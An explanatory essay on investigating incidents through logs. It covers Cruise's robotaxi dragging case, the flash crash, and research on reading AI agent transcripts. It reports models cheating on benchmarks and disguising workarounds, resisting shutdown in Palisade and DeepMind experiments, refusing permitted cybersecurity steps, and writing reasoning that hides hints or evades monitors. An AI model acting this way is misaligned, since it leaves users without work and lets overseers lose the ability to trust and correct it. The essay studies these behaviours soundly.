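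The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Just before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after this kind of side impact. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept its position as a stopping place.

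A log of only the software's conclusions would therefore have shown a side collision followed by the correct manoeuvre. Exponent could correct this account because Cruise also had the camera footage and wheel data. The left wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop.

Cruise's staff worked out most of this quickly. At 3:45 the next morning, the director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, told colleagues that the taxi seemed to have moved with the pedestrian under it. A 45-second video from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14, but nobody received a notification until the rest of the car's data had uploaded at 6:28. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials that day.

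| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed them | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | An interrupted video, then a full copy by 1:40 p.m. | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | No |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video | Yes, according to Cruise's staff |
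| Journalists | A 21-second clip that left out the dragging | No, and some were told that the car stopped immediately |

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff had meant to disclose the dragging to officials by playing the full video and letting the "video speak for itself". They expected the officials to notice the dragging and ask questions. At a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But during the briefing the video kept freezing, Wood paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement.

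Even with a better internet connection, viewers might have missed the dragging. Two people familiar with the video said it was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). A Cruise vice-president who presented the video to the mayor's office said she had not noticed the dragging. Cruise's chief legal officer attended the DMV meeting but mostly watched the officials' reactions, and said he left still unaware of it. The recording was accurate, but people who had good reason to pay attention still misread the car's actions.

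Cruise had a far better record of the collision than of its own conduct afterwards. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, while all but one of the Cruise participants said Wood had played the full version. A forensic examination of his computer showed that he had the full video and had shared his screen, but not which version he had played. Cruise's incident database recorded who had opened it, but not who had looked at the photographs of the scene, some of which showed a trail of blood. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation also failed to establish exactly what the remote assistance team had seen. Interview notes from an earlier internal review quoted one operator as having seen and heard "the bumps". By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of this operator and a colleague, Cruise had made mass layoffs, and neither gave an interview.

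NHTSA staff did find the dragging when they watched the full copy. They told Cruise on 13 October that the second movement concerned them, and the agency opened an investigation three days later. The DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In this case, an independent review of the complete recording worked much better than a briefing by the company.

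NHTSA penalised Cruise for leaving the dragging of a pedestrian out of its written crash reports, even though the agency had received the full video before the first report. The agency's form asks for a description of events before, during and after a crash. The paralegal who drafted the first report did not know about the dragging. For the second, he asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, and reported that there was nothing new. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in an update on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed for it. Cruise paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It had to explain the crash as well as hand over the recording, whereas the AI Act's rule on handing over logs requires only access.

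California's utilities commission, the CPUC, had also asked Cruise for information. Cruise's staff said the CPUC had declined an offer to see the video, but a CPUC employee declared under penalty of perjury that they had received no such offer. Cruise proposed to settle for $75,000. In a ruling, the CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had not given a full account. Cruise eventually paid that amount, $112,500, which was the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024).

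The most serious disagreement was about intent. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had sought to mislead regulators. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned the written report and Quinn Emanuel's finding was largely about the briefings, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But anyone who had read only the company's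 review would have had a milder view of Cruise's conduct.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the suspension must have cost. Cruise stopped all its US driving operations, recalled its software and lost its chief executive.

Cruise might have been more open with investigators who had no power to punish it. Quinn Emanuel described an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and every agency that Cruise briefed could restrict its business or refer the case to one that could. However, most of the penalties were for incomplete disclosure, so Cruise could have avoided them by describing the dragging. A no-blame investigation would still need some penalty for withholding evidence. The AI Act doesn't separate investigation from enforcement, since the national authorities that receive reports of serious incidents also enforce the rules.

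### The flash crash and the database that followed

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC, which regulates shares, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published a preliminary report 12 days later. Their final report followed on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

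The delay occurred even though the SEC had extensive records. It analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities at every exchange for each millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). But the exchanges and brokers kept separate records, and no common identifier connected a customer's orders across them. Investigators first had to assemble a picture of the whole market, and they also interviewed traders.

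The final report by the CFTC and SEC staff traced the crash to an investor who was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the investor used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If V is the volume in one minute, the target for the next is

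sales = 0.09 × V

This rule is dangerous when volume rises without new buyers. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm tries to sell 9,000 in the next. Fast traders buy some of these and immediately resell them to each other, which pushes volume up to 200,000. The algorithm then tries to sell 18,000. The report found that something like this happened. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

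CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed the explanation. It said that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the investor sold more than half of them while prices were recovering. Neither point contradicts the trading records, and the disagreement was over cause. A small share of the day's volume can still have a large effect within a few minutes.

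In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made it look as though more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The official investigators had missed the pattern, and their 2010 report did not mention him, although his orders were in the exchange's data. According to press accounts, a private trader found the pattern while studying old market data and tipped off the authorities. Economists still disagree about how much Sarao contributed to the crash.

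In response to the fragmented data, the SEC ordered the exchanges in 2012 to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US shares and options. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Firms report in a common format, usually by the next morning, and the system connects the stages of each order as it passes between firms. Exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, and brokers within 50 milliseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast trader to react many times.

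The database should make another reconstruction much faster, but it does not cover futures, including the contracts at the centre of the official account of the flash crash. Investigators would therefore again have to combine the SEC's data with the futures exchange's.

Its central budget reached roughly $250 million a year by the mid-2020s, on top of what firms spend on reporting. The exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding arrangement.

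Critics also object that the government collects the trades of millions of investors whom nobody suspects of anything, and that a single database is an attractive target for hackers. Opponents sued in 2024, arguing that the collection amounts to an unconstitutional search. The SEC had already dropped the requirement to report social security numbers, and in 2025 it dropped names, addresses and birth years for individual US customers. This seems a sensible compromise, because investigators can still use a code to follow a customer across firms and ask the broker for a name when they need one. A similar arrangement could work for agents' logs, although a customer's email to an agent is much harder to anonymise than a share order.

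### Would a black box work for an AI agent?

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot's sensors detected and relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need these data to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that no one could assign responsibility without knowing this. They also doubted that the public would trust robots without this transparency. They and their colleagues later proposed staging mock robot accidents, with volunteers as the witnesses and investigators. This is valuable because it tests whether people can use the recording as well as whether the recorder works.

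Gregory Falco and colleagues made a broader proposal in 2021 for highly automated systems, including driverless cars and medical software. They wanted risk assessments before use, audit trails during use, and independent auditors to check compliance with local rules. They argued that earlier AI principles had been too costly and too hard to enforce, and that independent audits would be more practical. These audits, like those in Illinois, would check compliance, not explain crashes, and Cruise's cameras would probably have passed one.

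The analogy with aviation works best for an agent's tool calls and their results, which separate code can record much as a flight recorder stores the position of a control surface. It works less well for reasoning text, because the model under investigation generates that text itself and nobody has a reference instrument to check it against. An aircraft's pressure sensor, by contrast, responds to the surrounding air, and engineers can calibrate it against a known pressure.

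The cockpit voice recorder is a closer match to an agent's log, since pilots can also leave out or misstate their reasons. On EgyptAir 990, the recorded words did not settle why the officer acted as he did, even though investigators had independent measurements of his actions. Someone investigating an agent should expect at least as much doubt about why it acted.

Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and chose a stopping manoeuvre on that basis, so Exponent could trace the dragging back to the error. A language model's written reason, however, does not necessarily determine what the model does next. The black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed would therefore explain less about such a model than about a robot whose program follows explicit rules.

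An agent's actions also spread across other companies' systems, so financial markets are a better comparison than a single aircraft. Suppose the refund agent's log shows that it requested the second €90 at 12:00:05, and the payment company's log shows that it confirmed the first at 12:00:04. Apparently, the confirmation could have reached the agent before it made the second request. But if the shop's clock was two seconds fast, the agent made the second request at 12:00:03, before the confirmation, and may have been retrying a payment that appeared to have failed. The Consolidated Audit Trail limits this problem with clock rules and shared identifiers. An agent's tools may belong to companies in several countries, though, and no single regulator could impose such rules on all of them or demand all their logs.

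Investigators of agents can use rerun tests, an advantage over investigators of the Cruise collision, which happened only once. But someone first has to notice a reason to investigate. A plane crash is obvious, and Cruise's system automatically gave the collision video priority. Two successful refunds of €90 would trigger no such alert, so a black box could record them perfectly without anyone ever checking the record.

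## What reading logs has corrected in the testing of AI agents

The best evidence that logs prevent misreading comes from people who test AI agents. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that anyone who sees only the score may misjudge what the agent can do, overestimate how useful it is in real work, or miss something dangerous that it did on the way to a correct answer.

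### What a pass or a fail can hide

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from METR, the UK AI Security Institute and other testers. In condensed form, their taxonomy looks like this:

| Problem | Causes that testers found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The score is too high | The agent looks up the answer, takes a shortcut or tampers with the marking | Agents that had to fix a bug found the repaired code in the project's later history |
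| The score is too low | Missing tools, faulty marking, refusals, deliberate underperformance | A marking bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one benchmark by 16% |
| The score predicts usefulness badly | Tight limits on time or steps, obstacles such as pop-ups, poor workmanship | Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing |
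| The score hides a danger | Costly actions, broken rules, dangerous reasoning | Web agents violated the policy they had to follow in nearly 40% of their successful tasks |

In the SWE-bench example, a maintainer can judge the finished code without a transcript (though Kirgis and colleagues count the final submission as part of the log). But a copied repair can look identical to one the agent worked out itself, so only a record of the run can show whether the agent copied it.

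These published cases show what reading logs can uncover, but not how often it changes a result, because teams that find nothing wrong with a score have little reason to write a paper about it. Some corrections are also tiny. The AI standards centre at NIST searched its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, for agents that had found the solutions online. Agents succeeded by cheating this way in at least 0.3% of the logs. NIST identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested.

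### Twenty-five faulty tasks at an imaginary airline

The most detailed case in Kirgis and colleagues concerns τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a customer played by another model, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. The usual score rewards reliability. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, its score for that task is

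C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. This estimates the chance that five runs in a row would all succeed. Eight successes in ten runs earn only 56/252, or about 0.22.

The researchers had results for 13 models. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, since both patterns suggest a broken task. Two language models then read the transcripts alongside the policy and the answer key, without seeing the mark, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

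- In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's own policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade.
- In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the marking contained an error.

When the researchers removed these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents had scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks were almost impossible to pass. Nobody knows how the agents would do on repaired versions, so the higher average doesn't show that they were twice as capable as people had thought. Removing tasks with low success rates would have raised the average even if the tasks had been fair, but this correction is convincing because the researchers could point to a specific fault in each task.

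They learned afterwards that a team at Amazon had already checked the same benchmark. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, when chance alone would have produced agreement on about 25. That is a good result, but it leaves nine tasks on which careful people disagreed about whether the test was at fault, even though they could consult a written policy and an answer key. (The language models flagged more tasks than either team did.)

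Reading the logs also revealed a difference between agents that the benchmark's overall scores didn't show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy didn't allow. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were roughly equal. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but a shop choosing an agent to handle refunds would want to know this.

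### Reading transcripts by the thousand

Kirgis and colleagues recommend four principles for log analysis:

1. Decide what the analysis has to establish, because this determines how much proof it needs. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases are enough, so the search should above all avoid missing any.
2. Check that the logs contain what the question requires. Nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without the full instructions it received.
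3. Write explicit criteria for the behaviour, and compare the resulting labels with human judgements on transcripts that played no part in writing the criteria.
4. Count how often the behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If agents cheat almost only in runs that they fail anyway, cheating has not inflated the score much.

For the last step they suggest a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the behaviour divided by the success rate without it. Suppose agents succeed in 30 of the 50 runs where they write their own tests, and in 20 of the 50 where they don't. The ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. But agents may write tests mainly when a task is easy, so establishing that the tests helped would take an experiment.

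*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cybersecurity tasks on which agents did surprisingly badly. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found only a few cases, because models refuse in many different ways. A tester who saw only the scores might have concluded that the agents lacked the skill, and one who relied on the word search would have thought refusals were rare. The paper also warns that browsing transcripts is not rigorous evidence by itself, though it can suggest what researchers need to count.

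The second principle is much easier to follow in a laboratory than in a shop. Testers write the tasks, control the scaffolding and can store every word, since a simulated customer has no privacy to protect. They usually have an answer key and can repeat a task as often as their budget allows. A shop's log may leave out even the agent's instructions, and a real complaint has no answer key. Log analysis is therefore likely to be less successful for agents in use than it has been in testing.

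AgentHarm is a benchmark that measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. Dubois and colleagues report that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it, so an agent could have learned from them that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will do in practice, where an unforeseen shortcut it found in testing may not exist. They are answering the objection that an agent that finds such a shortcut has still succeeded, and that testers should accept the result. Who is right can matter a great deal, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

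METR measures a model's 50% time horizon on software tasks. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The hours are human working time, though the name can suggest otherwise. A horizon of ten hours does not mean that the agent can run for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

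GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Three ways of treating these attempts gave three very different horizons:

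| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

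METR said none of the three was a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the problem properly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as the same as doing the work. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three methods, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

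A transcript can show that the model took the hidden answer, but even a more detailed one would not show whether the model would have solved the task without it. METR could find out by closing the loophole and running the task again, though the model might then find another. In the meantime, METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

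Testers also define cheating differently. NIST's definition includes some cases in which a model breaks no explicit rule in its instructions. A tester with a narrower definition could read the same transcripts and report less cheating. Anyone who publishes a cheating rate should therefore publish the definition with it.

METR found it reassuring that the model cheated and concealed things so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, and it means that a log with no sign of misconduct could come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misconduct well.

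Few outsiders could check METR's reading. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning text under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

### Why did models resist being shut down?

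In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models resisted being shut down. Palisade gave the models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could continue. o3 sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

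The transcripts clearly showed the sabotage, but they fitted several explanations. The model could have been preserving itself, trying to finish the maths, or treating the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated this with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar environment and began by reading the reasoning text of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini failed to comply despite an advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least save its progress.

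This suggested that the model had two conflicting instructions and did not know which came first. To test the idea, the researchers changed the conditions and ran each version 1,000 times:

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original, with no advance warning | 7% |
| The user warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| The user adds that the shutdown takes priority over everything else, and explains how to comply | 100% |
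| As above, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

The 93% in the first row is Gemini's rate of non-compliance, not its rate of sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Sometimes Gemini took no action because, according to its reasoning text, it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. A reader who saw only the actions would have counted that as resistance.

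The reruns are strong evidence that unclear instructions caused most of the behaviour in this environment. They are weaker evidence about which part of the clarification mattered, because the third version changed both the priority of the shutdown and the explanation of how to comply. The model complied in all 1,000 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance could return in a modified environment.

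They also used Gemini to classify its own reasoning text, and people checked a sample of the results. In 33% of the non-compliant runs of the original version, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The figure was 89% in the non-compliant runs after an advance warning, though there were fewer of these. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that this is the next puzzle. But if the model was treating the situation as a test, its calm response to the threat of being wiped is also weaker evidence, because it may have treated that threat as part of the test too.

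*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises further tests that Palisade ran on thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction, that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. When the instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

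Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves, so part of the difference between the two sets of results came from the wording. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied one kind of task in which no model could do serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. He concludes that little can be inferred from the results about what a model would do if its actions threatened a catastrophe.

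The two teams disagree less than the exchange suggests. A Palisade researcher later wrote that both sides attribute much of the behaviour to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed a general will to survive. People still disagree about how reassuring this is. In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one critic argued that an agent with almost any goal can work out that a shutdown would get in the way, so agents will keep reasoning this way in new situations. The critic added that a clear instruction about shutdowns would not prevent other unwelcome actions that help with a task. A defender of the DeepMind analysis replied that a model which takes its goals from its instructions is much easier to control than one with its own goals, because users can also tell it what to prioritise.

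The transcripts and reruns cannot settle that argument, because it concerns future models with longer tasks, but they did answer a narrower question that matters to anyone who uses an agent today. Rajamanoharan and Nanda regard the behaviour as a sign of accident risk, where an unclear instruction causes harm that nobody intended. An agent that disables a safety control because of a badly written prompt is still a serious problem for its owner, but rewriting the prompt may fix it.

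### Anecdotes and words for states of mind

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on AI scheming. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace was also enthusiastic until he documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and saw on the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

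Summerfield and colleagues criticize the literature on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, using unclear theory, and exaggerating its interpretations. One of their examples is the well-known story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not browse. The transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot check what other hints the model received.

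A study's definitions can also lead it to attribute a motive that a model may not have had. One study of models playing chess against a strong program reported that some hacked the game. This seems fair for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study defined hacking to include unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model making such a move might simply have played badly.

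They criticise the shutdown experiments for a similar reason. A model told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down will waver between the two instructions. It would presumably also waver if it had to recommend one dessert but learned that another was better, and nobody would consider that dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair to Palisade, because disabling a shutdown mechanism can have far more serious consequences than recommending the wrong dessert. But it does identify the missing control condition, which the DeepMind reruns came close to supplying by removing the conflict.

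They recommend that future work report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions, and define in advance what would count as scheming. They also recommend care with words such as "pretend" and "know". They regard a model's statement in its reasoning text that it intends to deceive someone as suggestive, but warn against taking it literally as the model's thinking.

Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and worked on several of the criticised studies, replied in a personal capacity. He largely agreed that research on how likely a model is to misbehave needs controls. But he defended the use of single cases when researchers are deliberately searching for failures, because one example refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. This seems right, as long as readers remember that a single case doesn't show how often the failure happens. The Palisade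 researcher added that it matters how hard someone searched before finding the behaviour, and said the shutdown result came on about the second attempt.

Hubinger rejected the advice to avoid words for mental states. He argued that avoiding them would make papers much harder for lay readers to follow, with essentially no scientific benefit. If a model is playing a character, those words can accurately describe the character, whatever is true of the underlying system.

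People who read logs for legal purposes may have to use such words, since developers in California must report certain deceptive behaviour by their models. Summerfield and colleagues offer a usable standard, which is that a model deceives only if it gives false information while maintaining an accurate internal representation of the facts. A developer could start by checking whether an earlier tool result contained the correct information. If it did, the developer could rerun the episode up to that point and ask the model directly, in a setting that gives it no reason to mislead anyone. A wrong answer would suggest that the original false statement was a mistake.

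## Experiments on recorded reasoning and the people who read it

Many of the disputes over test logs depended on reasoning text, because an agent's actions rarely show why it took them. A reader can get the cause of a model's output wrong because the text leaves out what determined it, or because the reader draws the wrong conclusion from text that includes the right information. Researchers have tested these problems separately, mostly with quiz questions and school arithmetic.

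### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

To find out whether reasoning text is faithful, a researcher has to know what determined the output without relying on the text. The usual solution is to plant the cause. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, and Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* developed the version that others have since copied:

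1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

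Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long, careful-looking reasoning is not a sign of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. An agent could therefore learn a shortcut in training and later use it without leaving any trace in its reasoning text.

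These rates were still better than those of older models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and five written hints (a sixth hint only reordered the answer options). The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

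How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged an answer key from "unauthorized access" in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 35.5%. If agents behave similarly, a log reader will find it easier to spot an agent using forbidden information than one giving in to a confident user.

### One model, four faithfulness rates

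DeepSeek-R1 has taken enough of these tests to show how much the method matters:

| Test | What counted | DeepSeek-R1's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Acknowledging the hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Describing the cue's influence | 59% |
| Young, strict method | A model judges that the answer depended on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young, loose method | A matching keyword is enough; a panel of models judges the rest | 94.8% |

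The last two rows describe the same runs. Young thinks his rates are higher than Anthropic's partly because his hints were more explicit and he defined acknowledgement more broadly. The provider may also have updated the model in the meantime. A faithfulness rate from one of these studies therefore can't be assumed to apply to an agent in a shop.

The results of Young's two methods differed most for the professor. The models acknowledged him in 97.3% of cases by the loose method and 53.9% by the strict one. The reasoning texts almost always mentioned the professor, but many did not present the answer as depending on his opinion. An investigator who searched the logs for "professor" would nearly always find it and could wrongly conclude that the model had disclosed his influence.

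Young also treated every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, but almost any change to a question can alter a model's answer. The hint may have had no influence in some of the cases labeled "unfaithful", so the true faithfulness rates could be somewhat higher.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for C. If the model finds a good one and writes it down, the text describes part of the real cause. The paper's experiments used small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Its objection is fair as a point about the word "faithful", but it would not help someone investigating the €180 refund. If the payment company's tool definition advised splitting large payments, and the agent wrote down a sensible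 argument for splitting them without mentioning the advice, the investigator would probably blame the wrong party.

Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, using a rough keyword count. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. He suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but his data don't establish this, because the prompt asked for a single option, which left little room for explanation. Whatever the reason, a log that keeps only the answers omits most of this evidence.

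### GPT-6 Astra's shorter reasoning

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the new model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect particular behaviour from the record. It is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, since a text can reveal that an agent cheated without fully explaining why.

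The measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A second model read records of Astra's runs and answered questions about them, such as whether a planted hint had changed the answer or whether the agent had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which is essentially

share of positive cases detected × share of negative cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

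| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer texts |
| Actions and outputs | Higher |
| Both | Generally lower |

Most of the decline in the first row occurred because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning texts were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they left out evidence that the monitor needed. In a few tests the problem remained even when the texts were equally long. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning text gave a justification that appeared independent of it. (Astra's final answers did cite the opinion more often than its predecessor's, which is a reason to keep both.)

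On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI doesn't regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but someone skimming a long log would be more likely to miss Astra's workaround.

Astra's higher score for actions is only partly good news, because on one task it scored better by being worse at hiding a violation, though it tried just as much to hide it. Astra is also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), it followed instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. As models get better at controlling this text, it becomes less safe for readers to treat it as an unedited by-product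 of the model's work.

OpenAI points out that its findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that the model breaks fewer safety and security restrictions than its predecessor. However, Astra's reasoning was also shorter and emptier in tests where nobody had asked it to hide anything. If later models continue this trend, OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence that current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

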